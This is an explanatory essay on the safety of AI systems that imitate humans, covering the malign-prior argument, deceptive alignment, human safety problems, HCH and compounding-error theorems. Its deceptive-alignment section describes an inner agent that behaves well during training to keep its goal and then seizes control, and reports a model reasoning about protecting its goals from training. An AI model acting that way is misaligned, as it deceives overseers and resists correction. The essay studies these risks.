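Xu uses an analogy to explain the seemingly absurd idea that the shortest route to a person's typing could run through another universe. In a modified version of the programming language Python, every character of a command must appear ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to spell out one command that runs whatever is inside quotation marks as ordinary Python. If the modified language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it.

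Xu estimates how short a program for such a universe could be. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. The rules, a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and a way of reading an output might together take about 16 bytes, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The data leading up to an important decision would contain perhaps a million bytes. If the beings cared only about the one universe in a million (or in a billion) whose predictor favours them, and only about the one decision in a thousand that matters, they could also give those cases between a billion and a trillion times as much weight. This is equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits. The program needs no extra code for their malice, because it specifies only a simple universe and the beings think of the strategy themselves.

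Cohen and Hutter object that the beings are superfluous. The hypothesis that intelligent beings chose an important and exploitable world and broadcast human behaviour from it can be shortened to the hypothesis that the data come from an important and exploitable world. This omits the beings but keeps everything that helped to predict the data. Christiano's case began from the observation that it takes a lot of information to specify where in the universe the data come from, which seemed to leave room for a shorter explanation. But the beings have to specify the same location, so their program needs just as much information to do it. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simplest explanation, we should believe in them too, since the argument would apply equally to everything we have observed.

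Wyeth (2025), who used to reject Christiano's argument, takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth points out that the ideal predictor doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it observes. Its data could as easily have come from the inside of a star as from a robot's sensors, so it needs extra bits to explain why they come from a place where someone makes decisions. Beings who want influence would simulate only such places, so a hypothesis that includes them already contains much of that explanation. This weakens Cohen and Hutter's reply, because a hypothesis without the beings has to specify what makes a world important.

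Wyeth nevertheless guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The beings' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and supply huge amounts of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a lot about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight over time as important moments pass without interference. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that a more general argument can be made without Solomonoff's scheme.

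If the argument worked, it would be the hardest of the six to guard against. The beings would make their false prediction when the decision was important, and they could do so in a file that looks like thousands of earlier ones, so no distribution shift is needed. But a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word and can't simulate a universe until life evolves in it. We can therefore infer very little from the argument about how a trained network will behave. It is more relevant to theorems about ideal predictors, including the kind that Cohen and colleagues analyse as a base model.

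### An inner agent that waits

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described in *Risks from Learned Optimization* how an inner agent might survive training by behaving well until it was over. The name for this possibility is *deceptive alignment*. According to Cohen and Hutter, the paper's examples involve systems trained by reinforcement learning, but many people believe that the argument applies to imitators too. They restate it for a neural network trained to imitate humans:

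1. Training could produce a network that simulates how a human might behave in the given context and outputs probabilities accordingly.
2. It could instead produce a network in which an inner agent with its own goal controls the output.
3. The agent believes that it is part of a program running on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how the network's parameters change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
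4. During training, it therefore makes sure that the network imitates well, so that its own parameters stay the same.
5. Once the network is in use, the agent takes control over humanity in order to achieve its goal.

Both networks would do equally well on the training data, so no one could tell them apart by their scores. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that the second kind might emerge, not that it was more likely than the first.

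The agent would deviate once it concluded that training had ended. It would need some difference between training and use to conclude this, so the argument requires distribution shift, but a very small shift could be enough. An imitator of the expense clerk might handle claims impeccably until it saw one dated later than anything in its files. Unlike Krueger's planner, which would deviate wherever its missing limit mattered, this agent would choose when to deviate.

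Cohen and Hutter doubt that the agent would acquire the beliefs in step 3. The agent exists only to the extent that it helps the network predict, which requires it to understand only what happens inside the current computation. It has never observed the network changing anything in the outside world, so it could just as well assume that its world ends when the computation does. It would also have to regard the network after the next update as itself, which it couldn't deduce from any fact about physics.

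This objection is weaker for language models than for most imitators. Their training text includes accounts of how developers train and use language models, and a model can't predict such text well without learning what it describes. But a model can know how language models work without believing that it is one and that its current answer will change it. Pure text prediction gives it little reason to form that belief, since the next word depends on what a human wrote, not on the predictor.

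Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove the agent. During training, the agent is useful only for letting the accurate prediction through every time. A network with a fixed "yes" in its place would predict just as well, and it could use the freed parameters to predict better. They don't think the agent could defend itself, because it can essentially only let the prediction through or block it, while each training update adjusts a great many parameters at once.

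Cohen and Hutter expect an agent's unused ability to scheme to decay as training continues, even if the agent shares all its parameters with the part of the network that simulates people. Such sharing might make the agent harder to remove, but they compare it to a network that learns both to identify what is in a picture and to name the artist in a recording. If training continues on pictures alone, the shared parameters adapt to pictures and the network gradually loses its ability to recognise artists. They acknowledge that this depends on the network's design and that the argument is not conclusive.

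The argument has a gap, because an update changes a parameter only to the extent that a slight change in that parameter would alter the prediction. If the agent outputs accurate predictions so reliably that slight changes to its goal make no difference to the output, the updates leave the goal unchanged. Many developers also shrink all parameters a little at each step, which would erode the goal, but not all do.

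If the agent's goal has no effect on predictions, training does nothing to create it either, so it is hard to see how the agent would arise. The goal would have to appear by accident, or as a by-product of something useful such as the ability to simulate human planners. Deceptive alignment remains possible in a pure imitator, but neither the original argument nor its adaptation includes a mechanism by which training would favour it.

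### Models that reason about their own training

The beliefs in step 3 have already been reported in a language model. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

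This report makes it difficult to dismiss deceptive alignment on the ground that networks don't form thoughts about their own training. But GLM-5.3's developers also used reinforcement learning, so the model is not a pure imitator. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for tracking the consequences of its actions, and Hubinger and colleagues gave their examples for that setting. The report therefore supports their original argument much more than the version about imitators that Cohen and Hutter reject.

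Imitation could also have produced this reasoning without any inner agent. People have written a great deal about AI systems that protect their goals from training, and a model trained on that writing can reproduce the idea. In that case, the model learned the tendency from the people it imitates.

Experiments on base models could help separate these explanations. If a base model reasoned about its own training only when continuing text about AI, imitation would be enough to explain this. The evidence for an inner agent would be much stronger if the model predicted human text accurately when the context suggested training, but made consistently different predictions for the same text when the context suggested training was over.

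## The view that humans themselves become unreliable in strange circumstances

The expense clerk may have refused £200 a dozen times, but nobody knows whether the clerk would refuse £5 million, or a caller who argued brilliantly that paying one false claim was the decent thing to do. If the clerk would give in, so would a perfect copy. Better training can't remove this lapse, because it comes from the clerk, and a more accurate imitator would only reproduce it more reliably.

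On this view, a person's good conduct shows only that they behave well in ordinary conditions. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a human as a badly designed AI, full of security holes, that has merely "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

### Human safety problems

Wei Dai set out this view in two posts in December 2018. LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety*, an index of posts on the subject, lists more of Dai's posts from 2021 and 2022. Dai noted that machine-learning systems do badly under distribution shift and have *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that look normal but make the system go badly wrong. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of either weakness.

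Dai was thinking mainly of the people whom AI systems serve. These systems might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, and their values would give more or less random answers. The systems might also offer pleasures that people can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's video games and social media. Even a system that sincerely tried to find out what people like would in effect be searching for adversarial examples, and it might come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Deliberate manipulation is also easier to automate than defence against it. A manipulator can check whether the target has changed their mind, but a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to write a test for that.

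One of Dai's examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem to be conscious have evolved by accident. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if they save it first but never mean to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Human instincts developed without any such cases. Refusing to shut anything down isn't a safe default, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

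Dai once thought of these failures as something like software bugs, which appear in rare cases, but came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly almost everywhere around it. On the earlier view, an AI that faithfully copies people would usually cope with an unfamiliar situation, but on the later one such situations are dangerous by default.

One researcher replied that the analogy with machine learning is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and often notice when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has also helped people cope well with a world very unlike the one in which they evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that this often protects people from manipulation by other people. But cults and Nazism show that this protection sometimes fails, and Dai doubted that it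 would work against a much more capable manipulator. History seems to support the researcher on novelty and Dai on persuasion. People have adapted to cities, money and aeroplanes, but this doesn't show that they can resist deliberate attempts to mislead them.

Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong, since they are the only standard for judging that person's choices. Dai answered that a random reaction to an alien situation is no more someone's real value than a preference caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. Often the person's own later judgement shows whether a choice reflected their values. If the clerk would take the £5 million and be ashamed of it for life, taking it would be wrong by the clerk's own values. This test fails when someone has been manipulated so thoroughly that they never regret the choice.

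Power is the circumstance most relevant to Cohen and Hutter's argument that a good imitator of humans wouldn't take over the world and let humanity die out. In an online debate about the argument, two commenters disagreed, without any data, about how many people would take $10 trillion. One held that very few would want it without broad consent from others, and that most people who came into money would just invest it. The other said they would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people took the $10 trillion, provided those people could keep and spend it.

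### Circumstances that only a copy faces

A copy may also face situations that its original never could, such as knowing that it is a copy. Christiano has reported two worries about simulated people. Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that they might conclude that they were probably simulated and change their behaviour, and Dai pointed out that they might act selfishly on behalf of the simulated self instead of the real one. For example, if a clerk is honest partly to protect a pension, a copy with no pension has less reason to be honest.

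How far this applies depends on the type of copy. A brain emulation could work out what it was and react to the discovery. A behaviour-cloned imitator predicts what the clerk would write. If it received a message saying that it was a copy, the accurate prediction would be the clerk's reply to that message, and the clerk would probably take the message for a joke. The imitator would therefore react like someone who really is a copy only if its developers asked it to predict the clerk in that position, and they would have no recording to check the prediction against.

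Many proposals run each copy for a short time, perhaps a day, and then reset it, largely for practical reasons. A commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a report by Goldhaber and Evans, explains that it is easier to collect data on what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. Developers can hire the person for a day and record the work, so a single day's work is the least strange of a copy's circumstances.

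The reset is stranger, because it takes away some ordinary protections. The real clerk can sleep on a decision, ask a friend, or recognise a caller who tried something similar yesterday. A copy that starts afresh each morning can do none of this, so an attacker can keep trying new arguments on it long after the real clerk would have stopped answering the phone. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 arguments works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

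Running a copy for a very long time, such as 500 years, avoids the resets, but there are no examples of a human thinking for that long. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, though it might still go wrong as a civilisation. He also noted that training on examples of people working for even a month would be impractical because there would be too few.

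Christiano expects people who think for long enough to converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. Dai finds this plausible for people who have plenty of time and friendly companions to argue with, but suspects it may be true only of the few who are especially good at reasoning. Yudkowsky compares thinking for longer to running a Go-playing neural network for longer, which improves its moves somewhat. Without information about who wins, the network's own evaluations are the only evidence of whether still more running time is helping. A person thinking alone for centuries would have the same difficulty.

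### Many copies and no overall view

In the idealised version of Christiano's plan to have many short-lived copies work together, a person called Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine. The machine answers Hugh's own questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so each Hugh can consult further Hughs without limit. Christiano named this *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In 2016 he thought it was the best available way to precisely define a person's enlightened judgement, although he said it had plenty of problems.

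In a limited version where each Hugh asks three questions and the chain stops five levels below the top, the answer depends on 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 Hughs. Most of them see a fragment, such as "Which of these two suppliers is more likely to deliver late?", and never learn the original question.

Yudkowsky objected that a system need not be decent just because decent people operate its parts. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's example of someone who speaks only English and sits in a room following written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person produces replies in fluent Chinese but doesn't understand them and, as Yudkowsky remarks, couldn't use them to order the food they like. Similarly, a copy's good character can affect only what the copy understands. Three copies that wouldn't knowingly help with a fraud might still contribute to one if the first drafted a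 friendly letter to a pensioner, the second listed the things that worry people about their bank accounts, and the third worked out when people are most likely to be tired.

Yudkowsky supported this argument with an engineering example. Each copy starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, but the copies must together invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. He thought that, however many copies there were, they could do this only by carrying out the steps of some larger program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then have no influence on what that program did.

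Christiano accepted that well-meaning copies can carry out a harmful process without knowing it, so he wanted to combine them without adding anything that selects for harm. He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be split into pieces, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

Using copies of one person adds a risk that an ordinary bureaucracy doesn't have. An argument that fools one Hugh will fool every Hugh who meets it in the same circumstances, whereas different officials might not all be fooled. Adding more Hughs to check the work therefore doesn't help with a mistake that they all make.

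### Experiments with people who see only a part

Researchers have tested real people in structures a little like these. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment, run from September to November 2018, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming problems. Each spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. They started 40 problems and solved four.

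This is less bad than it sounds, because the volunteers worked for an average of 72 minutes per problem (48 hours in all), and Goldhaber and Evans expected one person working alone to need between 20 and 90 minutes. They made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and they thought practice might have improved the results. The longest relay is more informative. It passed through 41 people over almost seven hours of work, and failed at least partly because of a mistake in a single line of code. Nobody found the mistake because ten minutes was too short to understand the whole program. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the entire turn to read, and making the most progress when someone had left a clear, self-contained next step.

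Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together judge its conclusion. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with supporting statements, each backed by a quotation from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the other steps, and the group accepted the claim only if every step passed.

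Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the group accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, so it judged 69% of the claims correctly. However, Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining the judges' ratings after seeing the results. Other reasonable choices gave an accuracy of 59% or 55%, because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

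The mistakes fit Yudkowsky's worry better than the percentages do. Under one of the less favourable settings, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting statements said the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

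So a group can reach a false conclusion even in an argument with about four steps, each of which looks reasonable to the person checking it. But both experiments tested competence, and neither gave people a chance to do harm without realising it. The participants were also different people. Copies of one person would presumably disagree less, which would make the results more consistent, but pooling their judgements would correct fewer errors.

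### Choosing the person and the conditions

One reply is to copy someone unusually trustworthy and keep the copy's surroundings normal. Dai suggested an emulated person in a safe, familiar virtual environment with other people for company, protected from manipulation and from situations they aren't ready for. An AI system could treat the considered judgement of such emulated people as its final authority. Dai thought running the emulations directly would take too much computing power. The system could instead learn from real people, but only as evidence of what the emulated people would conclude. If the real people were later corrupted, the system could stop relying on them.

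A critic of this idea trusted people in a situation more than people reasoning about it from a distance. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it himself, and then quickly changed his mind. Christiano answered that the protected person could choose any experience they expected to improve their judgement, and the critic accepted this. The protection keeps people from having to face such experiences too early.

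Developers can also keep each task ordinary. Comparing two suppliers, for example, is something Hugh does at work, and the records show how he does it. This helps against temptation and confusion, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's objection, because a harmful project can consist entirely of ordinary tasks. A wary Hugh could refuse any question whose purpose he didn't know, but Christiano acknowledged that the more guarded the person is, the less the whole system can do.

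More time to deliberate should help with decisions that people make badly in a hurry, but it is less clear that it helps with strange moral questions. One commenter told Dai that reflection is dangerous and instinct is the safeguard, because a grand theory may imply that a whole class of people should be killed even though people feel instinctively that this is wrong. Dai replied that instinct can't be trusted on questions like the one about the creatures in the game, and later suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other. A deliberating copy would then have a reason to stop when the two disagree, but Dai conceded that it isn't clear what the safe choice is for someone confused about their own values.

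## Whether small copying errors grow as the imitator acts

The unfamiliar situations discussed so far have mostly come from outside the imitator, such as an enormous bribe or a wholesaler coming up for sale. An imitator can also get into unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes (self-induced shift). If this happens easily, a low error rate on the recorded data is weak evidence of how closely the imitator will follow the human through a long task.

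Learning theorists have studied this problem since at least 2010, and their results appear to conflict. Depending on the assumptions, the imitator's shortfall can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task, with the square of that number, in proportion to it, or not at all.

### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on how much worse an imitator can perform than its demonstrator when its own actions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps in the task.

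Suppose that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state and that each step has a loss between 0 and 1. The imitator picks a different action with an average probability of ε per step in the states the demonstrator reaches.

1. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done. It is therefore still in states that the demonstrator reaches, and the measured error rate applies.
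2. The chance that it makes any mistake in H steps is therefore at most H × ε.
3. After the first mistake, the measured error rate no longer tells us anything. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1 more than it would have cost the demonstrator, and there are at most H of them.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most H × Hε, or H²ε.

Suppose an imitator takes over a firm's cash book, in which each line carries forward the balance from the line above. It gets 1% of lines wrong, and one mistake makes every later balance wrong too. Line t is then correct only if the imitator has made no mistake in lines 1 to t, which has a probability of 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of wrong balances is

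H − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᴴ),

which is about 0.5 in a book of 10 lines and about 37 in a book of 100. A book ten times as long has about 70 times as many wrong balances. If the same imitator rules on separate expense claims, where each mistake costs only its own step, it gets 0.1 wrong in 10 and 1 wrong in 100.

The number of errors can't keep growing quadratically, because it can't exceed the number of lines. In a book of 1,000 lines, about 901 balances would be wrong. The length of the run therefore matters most while the chance of a mistake somewhere in it is still rising towards certainty.

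No better bound is possible from the error rate alone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a system learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use must predict from its own previous output. With an error rate of 1%, the formula gives an average of about 0.5 mistakes in 10 items and 29 in 100, even though a second error can cancel the first.

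### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's mistakes

An obvious remedy is to find out what the demonstrator would do in the situations that the imitator gets itself into. Ross and colleagues turned this into a method called *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
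4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new imitator on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off at any point. A human demonstrated the steering. An imitator trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were very similar and didn't teach it to recover from its mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images in each round, and after 15 rounds the imitator no longer fell off.

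In the second test, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's state. The program always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The behaviour-cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration had started from that position. DAgger added such positions to the dataset, and the imitator learned to get free.

DAgger's guarantee depends on *recoverability*, how well the demonstrator could repair a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. If ε is now the error rate in the states the imitator itself reaches, the extra cost is at most u × H × ε.

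This follows from comparing a run in which the imitator hands over to the demonstrator after 50 steps with one in which it hands over after 51. Their expected costs differ only because the imitator may disagree with the demonstrator at step 51, which adds at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes H of these one-step changes, each adding at most u × ε on average.

If the clerk would check the cash book against a bank statement and correct the balance on the next line, u is about 1. An imitator that had learned to do the same would get about one balance in 100 wrong. If nobody can correct an entry, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), earlier theory established that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case even if the learner can question the demonstrator. Some mistakes, such as deleting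 the only copy of the accounts, cannot be repaired.

The guarantee also requires that the imitator can fit the demonstrator's answers across all the states it has visited. If it can't, ε stays high however many rounds the developers run.

DAgger is also often impractical, because somebody has to answer all those questions, and nobody could put them to all the writers behind a base model. The answers may be poor in states the demonstrator would never have reached. A driver can easily say how to steer away from the edge of a track, but Dai's argument that people behave sensibly only in a small range of situations applies to stranger questions.

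### Why a longer task need not be harder to copy

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without asking the demonstrator anything. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds for any given error rate, but that rate can fall as demonstrations get longer, because they contain more decisions to learn from.

Suppose the imitator learned from a fixed number of complete cash books. If each book had 100 lines instead of 10, the imitator would see ten times as many lines, and its error rate might be 0.1% instead of 1%. It would then get about 4.9 balances wrong in a new 100-line book, compared with 0.5 in a new 10-line book at the 1% error rate. In both cases, about 5% of the balances would be wrong.

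The theorem makes this precise for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state. It relies on the fact that the log losses of all the steps in a run add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions. Training on log loss therefore fits the distribution of whole runs. With enough demonstrated runs, the imitator's distribution of runs must be close to the demonstrator's, and the number of runs required doesn't depend directly on their length.

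Closeness over whole runs limits the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. This chance is the same whether we follow the demonstrator's runs or the imitator's, because the two are identical until the first departure. The shift in situations after that departure therefore adds no further factor of H. A run with a departure can lose at most R, the largest possible total reward, so the whole shortfall is at most

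8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails because the demonstrations were unrepresentative.

With a million candidate policies and 14,000 demonstrated runs, for example, there is a 95% chance that the shortfall is at most 1% of R, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the job, this limit does not depend on the horizon. If every step can earn 1, R equals H, so the limit grows in proportion to the horizon, from 1 in a run of 100 steps to 10 in a run of 1,000.

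The result has several conditions. The total reward must be bounded, because the guarantee is a fraction of R. The imitator must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models and nearly all practical imitators do. An imitator with a separate policy for each step has far more to learn in a longer task, and the quadratic growth returns if every step earns a reward.

For human demonstrators, the most important condition is that the candidates include the demonstrator's exact policy. A neural network of a given size probably can't represent any particular person's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues show that the horizon-free guarantee still holds if some candidate is close to the demonstrator over whole runs, by a strict measure. However, a candidate that is slightly wrong at every step will usually be further from the demonstrator over a long run than over a short one, so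 this condition can make the guarantee depend on the horizon again.

The theorem also assumes that the environment responds to actions in the same way during use as it did during the demonstrations.

People are also inconsistent, like the clerk who approves 80% of taxi fares without a receipt. Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for demonstrators who act partly at random. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the shortfall below a fixed amount still does not depend on the horizon. But if every step earns a reward, that number can grow with the square of the horizon.

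For example, suppose that at the start of each job a worker chooses between two approaches, each half the time. One earns 1 on every later step, and the other earns nothing. An imitator that picks the worse approach 51% of the time earns on average about 1 less than the worker in a job of 100 steps. Estimating the worker's frequency to within about one percentage point takes roughly 2,500 recorded jobs. To keep the loss to about 1 in a job of 200 steps, the imitator has to estimate the frequency to within about half a percentage point, which takes about 10,000 recorded jobs.

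No method can avoid this in general, even by questioning the demonstrator. The growth becomes linear if no single action can change the rest of the run by more than a fixed amount, for better or worse. The worker's first choice violates that condition.

DAgger can still be better for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a task of only two steps in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random pattern and the second can correct for a bad first one. Behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern, but an interactive learner such as DAgger can get the first action wrong and quickly learn the correction.

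### Experiments on the horizon

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four simulated tasks. In each, the demonstrator was a neural network, and the imitator was a network of the same design that started from random parameters. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total reward was the same at every horizon.

The first task was to make a stick figure walk to the right, and the second was to play the Atari game Beamrider. As the tasks lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's shortfall stayed roughly constant in the walking task and shrank slightly in Beamrider.

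The results were less favourable in the other two tasks. An imitator steering a car around obstacles did slightly worse on longer courses. A small language model that had to close a series of brackets in the right order did clearly worse on longer ones. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because completing a longer string of brackets takes a more complicated policy. They used the size of the demonstrator network's parameters as a rough measure of complexity. This size grew with the horizon, and grew much more for the brackets than for the car.

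These experiments confirm that errors need not compound when the theorem's main conditions hold. But Foster and colleagues met those conditions by giving the imitator the same design as its demonstrator, which no one can do when the demonstrator is human. The bracket task may be a better guide to human work, where longer jobs often require keeping track of more.

### Actions that can be slightly wrong

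The bounds so far count mistakes, which makes sense when the clerk can only approve or reject a claim. But a driver turns the wheel by some angle, and an imitator will almost never match that angle exactly. It would then be counted as wrong at almost every step, even if it were never off by more than a hundredth of a degree, and the bounds would be useless. For actions like steering, the important question is whether small errors stay small.

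Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small copying errors can grow rapidly even in *stable* systems. In these systems, the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both under a fixed series of actions and when the demonstrator is in control. For some families of such systems, an imitator's error in use is at least about 1.05ᴴ times its error on the demonstrator's data, where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200, although the guaranteed error stops growing once it reaches a certain ceiling.

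The result applies to imitators whose average action changes smoothly with the current state, depends on nothing earlier, and has at most a fixed amount of random noise added. It holds for any training method that uses only demonstrations, even if the learner is given the rule for scoring its performance.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with a demonstrator who keeps it stable but would make the other one unstable. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system the imitator is in.

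In a simplified example, two devices drift sideways, and each would halve its distance from the centre line at every step if left alone. The first device's operator steers against the drift by 0.8 times the distance, so each step leaves the device at 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 times its previous distance, slightly over the line on the other side. The second device's steering is wired the other way round, so its operator steers in the opposite direction and gets the same result. If an imitator applies the first operator's rule to the second device, the steering adds to the drift, and each step multiplies the distance by 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. An error of one millimetre grows to about 19 centimetres in 20 steps.

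In this example, the imitator could avoid steering, and both devices would drift back by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues ruled out this solution by using systems with more than one dimension, in which an imitator that did nothing would copy the demonstrator badly on the recorded data. Any smooth imitator that copies well makes one of the two systems unstable, and it has no way to determine whether it is controlling that one.

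Developers who knew how the system responds to actions could prevent errors from growing exponentially by restricting the imitator to policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable to begin with, exponential growth can be unavoidable for any imitator that learns from demonstrations alone.

They also identify several ways out for stable systems:

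- **Spread-out data.** If the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around the usual path, simple behaviour cloning works, provided that the demonstrator keeps the system stable. The imitator can then learn how the demonstrator responds to small deviations.
- **Action chunking.** The imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. It can't respond to an error it has just made, so it can't make that error worse until the chunk ends, and a stable system has time to damp it.
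- **Diffusion policies.** These start from random noise and refine it into an action, so the amount and pattern of randomness can vary with the state. The proof doesn't cover such policies.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their difficult systems and measured how far each imitator strayed in a direction the demonstrator never moves in. With ordinary behaviour cloning, errors compounded badly. A diffusion policy did better, and choosing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. Taking no action or random actions produced larger errors at first, but these didn't accumulate, and both approaches eventually strayed less than every trained imitator.

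The theorem shows that some hard cases exist, but not how common they are, and robots trained by behaviour cloning often work. The exponential result also doesn't carry over directly to language models, because text is made of discrete tokens. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether language models drift in long runs.

### Findings from robotics in 2026

Several papers from 2026 examine how often errors grow in practice and why chunking helps. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that chunking shortens the effective horizon. A robot that performs 80 actions in chunks of eight makes only ten decisions, so it has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes.

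*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that chunking helps only because the imitator makes fewer decisions. It proves that errors can double with each step, growing as fast as 2ᴴ over H steps, and that chunking reduces this growth. But an imitator that makes a fresh decision at every step, using an earlier state instead of the current one, gets exactly the same reduction. In both methods, the imitator acts on information from before its latest errors.

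Chunking is a good remedy only if errors shrink while the robot isn't reacting to them. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested this by tracking errors after they entered a system, both when the system finished its chunk and when it chose new actions in response. Errors clearly shrank in few states, and growth was common among the states where the measurement was conclusive. The growth was fastest at first and then levelled off, so a single exponential rate describes it poorly.

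The paper concludes that developers shouldn't rely on standard imitation to teach an imitator to recover from errors. It recommends disturbing the imitator during training so that it encounters the deviations it will have to correct. This is the same remedy as the spread-out data in Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem, and it serves a similar purpose to the questions put to the expert in DAgger.

Developers might also try to make the more favourable theory apply by dividing continuous actions into a limited number of discrete ones. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the resulting rounding errors can compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that sorting actions into simple bins can keep the rounding error when the imitator acts comparable to the error on the demonstrator's data. Some learned rounding methods fit the training data well but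 can cause much larger errors when the imitator acts, because they don't vary smoothly.

The machinery that carries out the imitator's actions can also amplify its errors. In many robots, the imitator chooses a target position and a controller pulls the arm towards it like a damped spring. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives the strongest guarantees for soft, heavily damped controllers and the weakest for stiff, lightly damped ones. The controller setting with the lowest prediction error may therefore not be the best choice.

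The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise holds that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success once the robot is acting, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it will encounter. In robotics, at least, compounding error is a common practical problem as well as a worst case in theory.

### Drift and purpose

These theorems limit the size of an imitator's deviations, or establish how large they can become, but they don't predict their direction. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues treats every departure as if it had the worst possible outcome, so it applies whether the imitator is secretly scheming or just copying badly. If an imitator departs from its demonstrator in at most 1% of runs, it can't scheme in more than 1% of them, unless the demonstrator schemes too.

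However, 1% of R is tolerable only if R itself is tolerable. 14,000 demonstrations may be plenty if the worst outcome is a month of wrongly paid taxi fares. But if it is an irreversible disaster, the firm might want the chance of a departure to be below one in a million. With the same million candidate policies, the formula would then require about 140 million demonstrated runs, and the one-in-a-million limit would apply to only a single run of the imitator in use.

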